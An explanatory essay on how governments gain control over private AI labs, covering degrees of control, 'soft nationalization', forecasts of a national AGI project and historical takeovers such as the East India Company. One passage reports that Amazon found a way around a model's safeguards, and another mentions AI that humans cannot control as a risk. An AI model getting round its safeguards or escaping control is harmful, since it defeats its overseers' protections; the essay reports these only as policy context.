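# When governments try to control private AI labs: political incentives and official attention

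## What counts as government control of an AI lab

Government control of an AI lab is a state's power to make decisions that the company's managers, directors and shareholders would otherwise make, such as what to train, how to guard it and whom to sell it to. An AI lab here is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability reached at the time.

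Government control of AI labs was a mostly theoretical subject until 2026. In March, the US Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and in June the Commerce Department imposed a rule that led the company to switch off its two strongest models. Both episodes set off talk of nationalization, but neither transferred ownership of the company to the state, which is what the term strictly means. Describing them requires more precise terms, and this section begins with who owns the labs now.

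### Who owns and funds the leading labs

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 and was worth $2.01 trillion at the start of trading, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). Most of its shareholders have little say. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Amazon owns 14.7 percent and Google 13.7 percent, all in non-voting stock, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Both also sell Anthropic computing power, and chip companies such as Nvidia and AMD bought shares alongside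 the listing, so some of the money invested in Anthropic returns to its investors. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments to future purchases and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.

OpenAI had not yet listed its shares on a stock exchange. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the commercial company after a restructuring, and its equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the Foundation's share at 26 percent and Microsoft's at 27 percent, but only the Foundation appoints the board. Amazon paid $50 billion for roughly 5 percent, according to a Financial Times figure cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Google DeepMind belongs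 to Alphabet, Google's listed parent company.

Legal authority over all three labs lies mainly with the US federal government. Their parent companies are American, and the federal government regulates their exports and buys their products. US states also pass their own AI laws. Britain has jurisdiction over DeepMind's London headquarters, and the European Union has jurisdiction over models offered in its market. China's government has no such authority over American labs but has a great deal over Chinese ones, which it steers through registration rules, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review's 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that these tools give Beijing little need to seize the labs.

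### Attention, willingness, capacity and control

A government controls an AI lab only when its decision makes the lab do something the lab would not have chosen itself. Official attention, willingness and capacity do not by themselves amount to control. Official attention is the time and staff that senior officials and legislators give to a matter, and it can exist without any wish to act. Willingness is a government's readiness to burden a lab, or accept a burden itself, to change what the lab does. Capacity is the legal power, expertise and money needed to carry out a decision.

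At the end of 2026, the US Congress was paying attention to AI labs, but it was not yet clear whether it was willing to control them. Democrats won both chambers in November, in an election where more than half of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI and data centers were a major factor in their choice. Incoming committee chairs promised investigations, and one senator joked about how much paper the subpoenas would use. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a month later nobody could say what form the effort would take. Some incoming chairs were lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction. Subpoenas may yet lead to measures that burden the labs, but at that point legislators had committed themselves only to investigating.

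In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was willing to control a lab but lacked the capacity to do so. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on classified US networks, under terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to the Hudson Institute, the Pentagon asked in early 2026 for unrestricted use for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which put the department's own supply of models at risk as well as hurting the lab. The label usually falls on firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) describes this as reportedly its first public use against an American company. On 27 August, a federal court in California ruled the label unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic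 IPO Preview* (2026). However, an appeals court hearing a separate challenge had declined in April to suspend the label, so the legal case was not entirely one-sided.

A government's capacity to control an AI lab depends on expertise as well as law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* points out that the leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do. Even a government with full legal authority may therefore not know when to use it.

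### Four degrees of control

Where control does exist, it comes in degrees, and the practical difference between them is which decisions leave the company.

| Degree | What the government does | What the company no longer decides alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visibility | Requires reports, tests models, sends inspectors | What to keep secret, and when outsiders learn of a new capability |
| Conditions | Issues licences, sets security rules | How much testing and protection is enough |
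| Direction | Orders or forbids a use, a release or a customer | Release dates, permitted uses, the customer list |
| Ownership | Holds shares that carry votes | Who sits on the board, who runs the company, whether to sell it |

The US government has sought visibility into AI labs since 2023, when President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense, to require developers to share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. President Trump's softer order of June 2026 rejected licensing and created a voluntary process for labs to give the government 30 days' access to a model before release. The Cairo Review calls this "state access without formal state control". Later that year, several companies signed an accord with the White House, and on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors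 by the end of the month and to aim for a board-level review of compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors hired by the companies give the government less visibility than its own inspectors would.

Conditions and direction are harder to separate than the table suggests. The Commerce Department's rule of 12 June 2026 was formally a condition because it required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, including its own staff, could use two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was the more dangerous because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 was a version for the general public with extra safeguards. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, so the licensing requirement had the same effect as an order to withdraw them.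 Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, describe it as the most significant US intervention in an AI company's operations up to then.

The government's next steps were also direction in substance. In late June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to government-approved entities, and OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", as Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. For a few weeks, the White House and the Commerce Department held at least part of the release authority, the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model becomes available. In OpenAI's case, they gained it through a request, without a published order. A company that expects to need chips, permits and contracts from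 the same government has reasons to comply even without an order.

Ownership does not always include the weaker levels of control, although it looks like the strongest. A state can hold shares without voting rights, and it can direct a company even if it owns no shares. Governments also do not have to move through the levels in order. The United States reached the level of direction in June, while its testing scheme was still voluntary.

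### Soft nationalization

Cheng and Katzke proposed the term "soft nationalization" in 2024 for growing state control over a company that stays in private hands. They were responding to forecasts of a single state-run AI project modelled on the wartime atomic bomb programme, which they thought unlikely. They group the US government's policy levers into thirteen sets, most of which run from mild to severe. To control model development, officials might ask to be told about large training runs, then require approval before one starts, then license developers, and at the extreme ban the work. To control sales, they might ask for a list of customers, then require identity checks, then approve individual contracts, and finally make a government agency the only distributor. Inspectors could work permanently inside a lab, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at power plants. Government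 ownership could range from a minority stake of perhaps 10 to 25 percent, through a "golden share" with a veto over major decisions and then a majority stake, to the whole company.

Their main claim is that as worries about national security grow, Washington combines more of these levers, until the line between regulation and nationalization blurs. They expect such combinations to satisfy the government in nearly all scenarios, with a full takeover as the last resort. They illustrate the progression with three hypothetical cases. In the first, rival states lure away researchers in 2027, and the government restricts some researchers' movements and stations liaisons in the labs. In the second, a Chinese breakthrough in autonomous weapons in 2029 leads to security clearances, permits for advanced chips and government representatives on company boards. The state buys a company only in the third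 case, set in 2035, after the startup's software makes tailored bioweapons easy to design.

The events of 2026 partly support this. Government approval of a lab's customers is well up the customer scale, and the United States reached it within two years, faster than the invented cases would suggest. But the Commerce Department lifted its June rule after eighteen days, and a court struck down the Pentagon's label. Some less visible effects of the June episode remained. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland, and Mythos 5 became available again only to a vetted set of American organisations. Controls accumulated, but some were also withdrawn, so counting only the new measures would overstate the trend.

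Cheng and Katzke also distinguish owning frontier AI from controlling it. A government that worries about cyberattacks, weapons and Chinese access wants a say over those matters. It gains little by acquiring the rest of the business, and a takeover would bring lawsuits, shareholder resistance and perhaps the loss of the American lead. One critic replied that this treats AI as a normal technology. If officials came to fear superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, the critic argued, legal and economic obstacles would no longer stop them, and the result would be full nationalization or something practically indistinguishable from it. The critic disputes how far control will go, but the distinction still holds, because a government could control a lab as fully as an owner would without owning it.

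### Two hard cases

A state that owns all of a lab's voting shares but never gives it an instruction has the capacity to control it. The state could replace the board tomorrow, and managers who know this may try to guess its wishes. But it has not changed any of the lab's decisions until it uses its votes or managers start changing their plans to suit it. None of the leading American labs is owned this way. The closest case is Anthropic. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever* lists Gulf sovereign wealth funds, which are state investment funds, among its shareholders. Foreign governments thus own part of the company, but the founders' 50.1 percent outvotes all the other shareholders combined.

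A share register can reveal little about who has influence. The shares Amazon holds carry no votes, yet Gold identifies Amazon as the partner that found a way around Fable 5's safeguards before the June rule. Amazon's influence came from its knowledge of the model and its access to officials.

A government that must approve a private lab's releases controls those releases without owning any of the lab. By some accounts, this was close to the American position by the second half of 2026. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use new frontier models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), but a White House official denied that it gives approvals for releases. The White House finalized an officially voluntary testing framework in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing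 AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it had not published the text. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. If he is right, the government can veto a lab's releases, while the owners keep their votes and profits and the lab still chooses its research, staff and prices.

The main objection to Cheng and Katzke's term "soft nationalization," which readers raised as soon as the proposal appeared, is that it covers ordinary regulation. Most American industries are heavily regulated. Drugmakers, for example, need permission before they sell a new medicine, but few people would say that the US government has nationalized them. If government contracts, incident reports and routine inspections all count as soft nationalization, then so does the ordinary treatment of banks, airlines and power plants, and the term no longer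 identifies a distinct kind of control. It also biases the debate, because people who would accept some monitoring of AI labs may balk if it is called a kind of nationalization. The critics preferred to speak of tiers or a spectrum, with industrial policy, regulation and nationalization kept distinct. Cheng and Katzke accepted much of this and agreed that the term was a poor fit for many of the individual levers, especially monitoring and oversight.

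The objection is sound for visibility and for most conditions, but it is weaker for direction, where how the government exercises control matters as well as how much it has. Drug approval takes a large decision away from the company, but under published rules that apply to every competitor. The June rule reached Anthropic in a private letter about two named products, and the framework that followed was still unpublished in October. "Soft nationalization" is a useful name for control in which officials decide case by case what a particular lab may do, while "regulation" is the better word for a general rule that binds the whole industry, even a strict one.

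## The argument that governments will take control of AI labs

Forecasts that governments will take control of AI labs usually start from the importance of the technology. If AI decides which countries are powerful, the reasoning goes, no state will leave it to private companies. That reasoning skips several steps. The full argument has five premises:

1. Frontier AI becomes decisive for national power.
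2. Senior officials recognize this while they can still do something about it.
3. Leaders who recognize it gain by acting.
4. The state has the legal power, money and expertise to act.
5. Controlling the labs serves the state better than buying their products or regulating them lightly.

If all five hold, the state takes control of the labs, whether or not it owns them.

The conclusion can be unlikely even if each premise is likely. If each of the five premises had an 80 percent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 percent. The true figure could be higher because the premises are not independent. A serious AI-enabled cyberattack, for example, could convince officials, give leaders a reason to act and persuade Congress to pay for it, all in the same month. A government might also take over a lab's decisions for other reasons,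 such as a contract dispute, even if no official believes that AI will decide the fate of nations.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He forecasts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at complex knowledge work. He expects the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027. In his forecast, a core team of a few hundred researchers then moves to a secure site, AI systems dramatically speed up AI research in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

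He doubts that this will look like literal nationalization, though he allows that it might. His model is the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would more or less voluntarily enter a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, and Congress would supply trillions of dollars. By the end of 2026 the government had restricted some releases but had not merged the labs. His forecast is for the following two years, so this neither confirms nor refutes it.

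Aschenbrenner uses two precedents, Covid and the atomic bomb, to argue that officials will recognize the stakes. In early March 2020, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. The government responded more slowly to the prospect of an atomic bomb. Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939 led to an advisory committee, and the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research. In March 1941, the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months, and the full effort began only in December. Aschenbrenner concludes that the government will respond to AI late and clumsily, but on an enormous scale. He expects a frightening demonstration to trigger this response, such as a model that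 helps novices make bioweapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the labs.

He spends most of the chapter on why the state would need control. He argues that a company cannot withstand the full force of Chinese espionage, so protecting a model's weights (the trained numbers that amount to a copy of the model) would require government vetting, constant monitoring of staff and work inside facilities built for classified information. He also thinks no chief executive or nonprofit board should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Regulation might be enough if AI developed slowly, but he considers it too slow for a period when the situation changes every week.

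The chapter contains much less about what leaders would gain by acting. Aschenbrenner assumes that frightened officials will act. He comes closest to discussing their incentives when he remarks that every member of Congress will have a strong opinion once Chinese infiltration comes to light, but a politician risks very little by having an opinion. He also says little about the state's capacity to act. He predicts that Congress will pay and defers the organizational details. He calls Washington dysfunctional and admits that he is not confident a government project would be competent. But he considers only how competence would affect the project's success, and it could also affect whether the project starts.

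Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a prediction that the project will happen whether or not anyone likes it. However, most of the reasons he gives are for why the United States would need such a project. Governments often fail to do what they need to do, so these reasons support the prediction only if officials see the need as he does and can act on it.

The forecast also depends on when AGI arrives. Within two months of its publication, Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. If AGI takes decades, the government has time for ordinary regulation, which Aschenbrenner accepts may be appropriate when progress is slow.

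### How strategic is an AI lab?

A technology can be important without giving the state any reason to control the firms that make it. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, define a strategic asset as one that requires attention from the highest levels of the state, because neither companies nor individual military services will manage it in the nation's interest. They express this as a product:

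Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or harm to people other than those making the decisions, so companies may invest too little in an asset or guard it too loosely. "Nationalization" measures how rivalrous the externality is between nations, meaning how far it favors one country over its rivals. The label is confusing because it does not refer to state ownership here. Basic medical research scores low because its benefits spread everywhere, while a jet engine that only one country can build scores high.

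Because the three factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any one of them is not strategic. Ding and Dafoe give the example of the M240 machine gun, which is important because infantry platoons cannot do without it, but is not strategic because most countries can easily build or buy such guns.

They describe three kinds of externality, which they call strategic logics:

- **Cumulative:** Early success makes later success easier, which keeps newcomers out. Chinese companies still lag in aircraft engines despite government support, because research is expensive and the learning curve is steep.
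- **Infrastructure:** An asset improves the whole economy or military, but whoever develops it captures only part of the gain. The German navy started work on radar in the early 1930s and shared nothing with the air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them but no fighters took off.
- **Dependency:** A country relies on a few suppliers that an enemy could cut off, and it has few substitutes. Germany imported nitrates for explosives from Chile, which produced almost 80 percent of the world's supply, until the British blockade stopped the shipments in the First World War.

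All three logics apply to AI, but Ding and Dafoe, writing before ChatGPT, considered the infrastructure logic most central. They compared AI to electricity, whose benefits took decades and many complementary inventions to arrive. If the comparison is right, AI could be decisive for national power even if no single lab is. A government would then gain more from spreading AI through its economy and armed forces than from taking charge of the company that trained the best model. The case for controlling a particular lab relies more on the cumulative logic, which concerns whether the leader can stay ahead.

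The table applies the formula to three kinds of company, using illustrative numbers. Ding and Dafoe treat the factors as continuous but use only ones and zeros in their examples.

| Company | Importance | Externality | Rivalry between nations | Strategic level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced chip maker | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| AI lab, foreign rival 18 months behind | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
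| AI lab, foreign rival 6 months behind | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Small-arms maker | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The chip maker scores highest because all three logics apply strongly. Few companies can afford to enter the business, better chips improve the whole electronics industry, and customers have few other suppliers. If the AI lab's model stays valuable for 24 months, and rivalry equals the share of that time before a foreign rival matches it, an 18-month lead gives a rivalry of 0.75 and a six-month lead gives 0.25. The shorter lead cuts the lab's strategic level by two thirds, even though the model is just as useful. Easy copying would probably lower the externality too, because newcomers could enter. If the externality fell to 0.4, the lab's level would drop to 0.09.

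The straight-line assumption may be wrong. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive in a military conflict, because AI systems that do AI research might make years of progress in that time. On his view, rivalry might still be 0.9 with a six-month lead, and the lab would score 0.57. A lab with a short lead is therefore more strategic if AI greatly speeds up AI development.

Estimates of the actual lag also differ widely, especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Aschenbrenner expected future open models to be a couple of years behind the best closed ones, which would put rivalry at about 1 in this example. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, claims that open models have already reached parity for most tasks, which would put rivalry near zero. His evidence is that Meta's Llama 3 matched models of GPT-4's class and that DeepSeek-R1,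 a Chinese model released in January 2025, matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. But these comparisons involve older models, and his paper came out three months before the dispute over Mythos 5. Open models could match closed ones at office work and still be many months behind at finding software flaws, which matters more to a defense ministry.

Control over an American lab will not stop Chinese engineers from developing the same methods themselves. Theft gives the state more reason to get involved, because the lab pays for its own security while the whole country bears much of the loss if that security fails. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that all the frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. If that is true, it raises the externality score and strengthens the case for state involvement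 in security, but it does not by itself justify government control over what the labs sell, or to whom.

### Will officials notice, and will they gain by acting?

The history Aschenbrenner cites gives some reason to doubt that officials will recognize the importance of AI in time. About two years passed between Einstein's letter and the full effort to build a bomb. Aschenbrenner expects the most dangerous phase of AI development to last about a year, so a similar delay could mean the government steps in after that phase is over. He acknowledges this possibility and says the remaining uncertainty is when the government will step in.

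Officials can also look hard for strategic technologies and still pick the wrong ones. Ding and Dafoe studied the late 1980s and early 1990s, when fear of Japanese competition led the US government, academics and industry groups to publish dozens of lists of critical technologies. In 1986 the government treated the whole machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports. Many of these tools were standard products that no single country dominated, and the limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were reducing American dependence on Japan. Meanwhile, military planners overlooked a rayon fiber needed for missiles and rockets until November 1988, when its only producer, a clothing company called Avtex, announced that it was closing. Officials and aerospace companies then negotiated a deal to keep Avtex open.

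If officials are this poor at recognizing what is strategic, they would probably take control late, after alarming incidents, by issuing hurried orders about whatever product caused the alarm. If they are better at it, they would probably act on their own tests before anything goes wrong. The June 2026 rule against Anthropic fits neither pattern neatly, because the government acted without waiting for a disaster, but the warning reportedly came from Amazon.

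Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are more confident that officials will notice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development. They expect the US government to recognize the possibility of human-level AI within a few years, and to start by helping the labs with security, funding computing infrastructure and tightening export controls. On this account, recognition could be gradual, since each small measure can bring officials closer to the labs and teach them more about the technology.

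Even officials who understand the stakes may have little to gain from acting. Restricting a successful company immediately hurts investors and customers, who know whom to blame, whereas nobody sees the disaster that a restriction prevented. Ideology can also discourage action. *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, in the Washington Examiner, reports that a forecasting exercise ruled out a new Manhattan Project because of the administration's view of the government's role in the economy. It favors a partnership like Operation Warp Speed, the program that sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines.

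Companies' support for regulation may make it easier for governments to act, but it also gave opponents an argument against it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government have the power to block training or releases, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how capable AI may become. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the regulated firms, because large labs could afford the rules and startups could not. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that the United States had passed no new laws in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first appeal. Eleven weeks around an election is a short time for Congress, so the delay is only weak evidence that legislators see no gain in acting.

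Public demands for government control are also weak evidence that it will happen. Adam Thierer, who opposes such control, argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for it. If he is right, these calls are little help in predicting which technologies governments will take over.

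If leaders gain little by acting, they should prefer hearings, voluntary agreements and orders that place no burden on voters. Policy should also swing from one administration to the next. Binding laws would come mainly after an event that made inaction politically damaging.

### Legal power, money and people

The US government may already have more than enough legal power to direct the labs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the president could use the Defense Production Act to compel companies to accept defense contracts and to control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. The government might make frontier training impossible anywhere else by claiming most of the necessary computing power for its own project. This would come close to banning private frontier labs, even though their shareholders would still own them.

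Money is a harder constraint, but perhaps not a decisive one. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program each cost about half a percent of GDP in their peak years, according to Barnett and Scher. That share of a roughly $30 trillion economy would be about $150 billion a year. Aschenbrenner's project would cost trillions. Even one trillion dollars spread over three years would be about 1.1 percent of GDP annually, twice the peak of the earlier programs. Congress spent far more than that in 2020, but everyone could already see the emergency.

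Skilled people are harder to acquire than chips or money. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalized Chinese lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to computing power. The Chinese government has much more power to coerce companies than the US government does, so the problem should be at least as serious in the United States. Ding and Dafoe cite research on stealth fighters, which found that much of the knowledge needed to build them is held by whole organizations, so a rival cannot acquire it by stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers. By the same reasoning, a government could seize a lab's offices and weights and still be unable to train the next model.

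A state with strong legal powers but few experts can forbid things more easily than it can run a lab, because a few officials can write an order but managing a training run takes the lab's own engineers. Such a state would probably block releases, restrict customers and demand access, while leaving the research to the companies.

### Control compared with buying or regulating

Governments usually buy technology without taking over the companies that make it. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* points out that every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet there was never a Manhattan Project for electricity. Steel, explosives and computing are also essential to military power, and the government is often not their largest customer. The post argues that AGI may turn out to be "intelligence on tap", an input that thousands of organizations combine with their own tools and knowledge.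 In that case, the government could keep its military uses secret without controlling the whole AI industry.

The post challenges Aschenbrenner to name the difficult step that the United States could stop China from reproducing. For the atomic bomb, that step was mostly producing the nuclear material. Aschenbrenner's answer would be the model weights and the algorithmic secrets behind them. A spy who copies the weights gets a finished product that took others years to develop, whereas no one can steal an electricity industry that way. This answer is strongest when a model can do valuable work without much supporting infrastructure and rivals cannot soon build something similar themselves.

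Even then, the state could help protect the labs without running them. The *Washington Examiner* article recommends that the government act as a "strategic security partner", supplying protection and guidelines. Aschenbrenner would reply that serious protection includes vetting researchers, watching them at work and limiting their freedom to leave. A private company normally makes these decisions about its own staff, so strong enough security would give the state considerable control over the labs.

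Grogan suggests that a government can also avoid depending on a lab by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers, where no company can withdraw it or restrict its use. He thinks this gives the state more control over the technology than any contract would. The option also weakens the case for controlling the labs, at least when open models are good enough for the job.

Grogan nevertheless argues that every technology with both civilian and military uses that changed the balance of state power came under government authority. His claim covers only national security applications, and much of the technology in his own examples developed outside government control. The US government built separate classified networks while a commercial internet developed alongside them. It also tried to control cryptography, but it spread beyond regulators' reach. This history supports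 his forecast of a separate, classified branch of AI development better than it supports a forecast that the state will run the commercial labs.

A further objection is how other countries would react. According to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Scale AI's Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warn that an American attempt to gain exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke fierce Chinese retaliation, perhaps a cyberattack. Barnett and Scher list seven ways a US national project could fail, including war, losing the lead to China, building AI that humans cannot control, and an authoritarian seizure of power by the people in charge.

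Barnett and Scher still think it likely that the United States will attempt such a project. This exposes a flaw in the fifth premise. It is enough for officials to believe that control will serve the state better than the alternatives, even if it won't. Arguments that control would end badly can weaken the forecast only if officials find them convincing.

If officials prefer buying, the government is likely to remain a customer of several competing labs and restrict particular uses, such as weapons design. It would have a reason to go further if one lab refused its terms and had something the government could not get elsewhere. If officials fear retaliation, the government is likely to avoid announcing a national project and perhaps negotiate limits with China.

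### A staged path and four triggers

A June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review describes how the state could gain control of AI labs without deciding to take one over. The government would first gain visibility into the labs, then grant conditional permission for certain training runs and releases. The next stage would be operational integration, in which labs develop some models in secret, depend on defense contracts and get priority access to chips and power, while the government directs part of their capacity. Outright nationalization would become a serious option only if these arrangements failed or a crisis occurred.

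The essay attributes the slow route partly to the labs' close ties to the rest of the economy. A takeover would disrupt cloud contracts, chip orders and energy deals, and it would raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property and the constitution that no one could settle quickly. A special regime for frontier labs, similar to the one for defense contractors, would avoid most of these problems. Such a regime is a more detailed version of the soft nationalization that Cheng and Katzke described.

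Four kinds of event could push Washington toward the stage of operational integration or beyond:

- **A capability threshold:** A model crosses a widely recognized line, for example by finding unknown software flaws or making biological engineering much easier.
- **Loss of visibility:** Regulators learn too late about a large training run or a jump in capability, or they cannot evaluate it independently.
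- **Military dependence:** Frontier models become central to cyber operations, targeting or logistics, and the state demands guaranteed access and the right to override the company.
- **A geopolitical shock:** China makes a breakthrough, a rival combines frontier models with its military in a threatening way, or a major loophole in controls on offshore computing comes to light.

The capability trigger depends partly on what the labs say. The essay argues that a company that withholds a model from the public because it is too dangerous has already accepted the main reason for state control. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects comparisons between AI chips and atomic bombs. The essay treats his objection as a warning that such comparisons can become self-fulfilling, because officials can more easily treat a lab's work as a weapon if the lab compares it to one.

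The triggers also change how the five premises relate to one another. If officials overlook a major advance, the original argument fails at its second premise, but in the essay their late discovery is a cause of tighter control. The military trigger doesn't require a belief in superintelligence, only dependence on software that a company could withhold. A geopolitical shock could make action attractive to leaders who previously saw no benefit in it. None of the four triggers gives the government more engineers or resolves the legal questions, so they explain why it would want more control better than they explain how it would succeed in exercising it.

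The list would be more useful if its terms were more precise. The essay does not specify who must recognize a capability threshold or how much military reliance counts as dependence, so almost any future intervention could seem to confirm its argument. A stricter test would include cases where a trigger occurred without any increase in control, or where control increased without a trigger. The essay also predicts that disputes over authority will lead to more government powers, yet the Commerce Department withdrew its June rule after eighteen days.

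Government control may also shrink the lead that makes American labs worth controlling. The essay warns that unpredictable American restrictions make open Chinese models more attractive to foreign governments, businesses and developers. If those customers switch, Chinese developers gain users and experience.

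## Private companies that governments took over

Governments took control of important private companies long before AI. In most of the cases below, a company ran out of money, a war overloaded it or a foreign buyer appeared, and the government responded by taking over some of the company's decisions, without first deciding that the company was strategic.

### The English East India Company

The East India Company started in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia. By the middle of the eighteenth century it had its own army, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighboring provinces, which left a private company governing millions of people. Parliament inquired into the company's new wealth, but mainly wanted a share of it. From 1767 the company paid the Treasury £400,000 a year, and ministers let the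 directors govern Bengal.

A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed millions of people in Bengal. The East India Company kept collecting the land tax and raised its dividend to 12.5 percent in 1771. The following year a London bank failed, credit became scarce, and the company could no longer pay its debts and asked the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773 and capped the dividend until it repaid the loan. The Regulating Act of the same year named a governor-general and four councillors to run Bengal, set up a royal court in Calcutta, and required the directors to show ministers their letters from India on revenue, civil government and war.

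News of the famine had reached London well before the loan request, but it did not lead to a law by itself. The loan let ministers set terms without confiscating anything, and they mostly gained more insight into the company's affairs.

The new system worked badly. Three of the four councillors opposed the governor-general, Warren Hastings, and could outvote him. Wars against the Marathas and Mysore ran up more debt, and in 1783 the company needed relief again. Charles James Fox, a leading minister, proposed a bill to hand the government of British India to seven commissioners named by Parliament, who would also control appointments there. His opponents warned that control of these appointments would let him reward supporters for years. George III pressed the House of Lords to defeat the bill and then dismissed the ministry.

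William Pitt's India Act of 1784 gave ministers much of the same power over policy but left most of the appointments with the company. A new Board of Control could read the directors' dispatches on government, war and revenue, and amend them before they left London. The company's directors still ran its trade. Politicians thus broadly agreed that the state should direct the company, and fought hardest over who would make the appointments.

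Parliament ended the East India Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading in 1833. After that, the company administered India for the British government, and its shareholders received a guaranteed dividend. In May 1857 soldiers in the company's army mutinied at Meerut, and the revolt spread across northern India. The Government of India Act of 1858 transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown. Shareholders collected dividends until 1874, when the government redeemed their stock. The formal takeover gave ministers less new power than it appears, because they had been able to overrule the company's directors since 1784.

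### Anglo-Persian Oil

The Royal Navy ran on coal, which Britain had plenty of. Oil gave warships more speed and range, let them refuel at sea and required fewer stokers. In 1912 the Admiralty, under Winston Churchill, ordered fast battleships that burned only oil, although Britain produced almost none.

The Anglo-Persian Oil Company had struck oil in Persia, now Iran, in 1908, but its refinery worked poorly and it was short of capital. Its managing director, Charles Greenway, warned officials that without support it might have to merge with Royal Dutch Shell, a larger group under majority Dutch ownership. A long supply contract would have secured fuel for the navy for a time, but unlike voting shares, it would not have let the government stop Anglo-Persian's owners from selling the company.

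In May 1914 the British government agreed to invest £2.2 million in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company for a 51 percent stake. The House of Commons approved the purchase in June by 254 votes to 18. The Admiralty also signed a twenty-year contract to buy fuel oil. The government appointed two directors with a veto, but the Treasury promised in a letter to limit the veto to matters such as foreign and military policy, a sale of the company, or oil sales that could endanger the navy's supply. Managers kept control of ordinary commercial decisions, including prices, staffing and the choice of most customers.

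Britain therefore had an ownership stake in Anglo-Persian but did little to direct the company. It sold its shares in stages between 1977 and 1987, when the company was called BP. Other governments have used smaller stakes more freely. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the closure of an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to the R Street Institute, which opposes such stakes.

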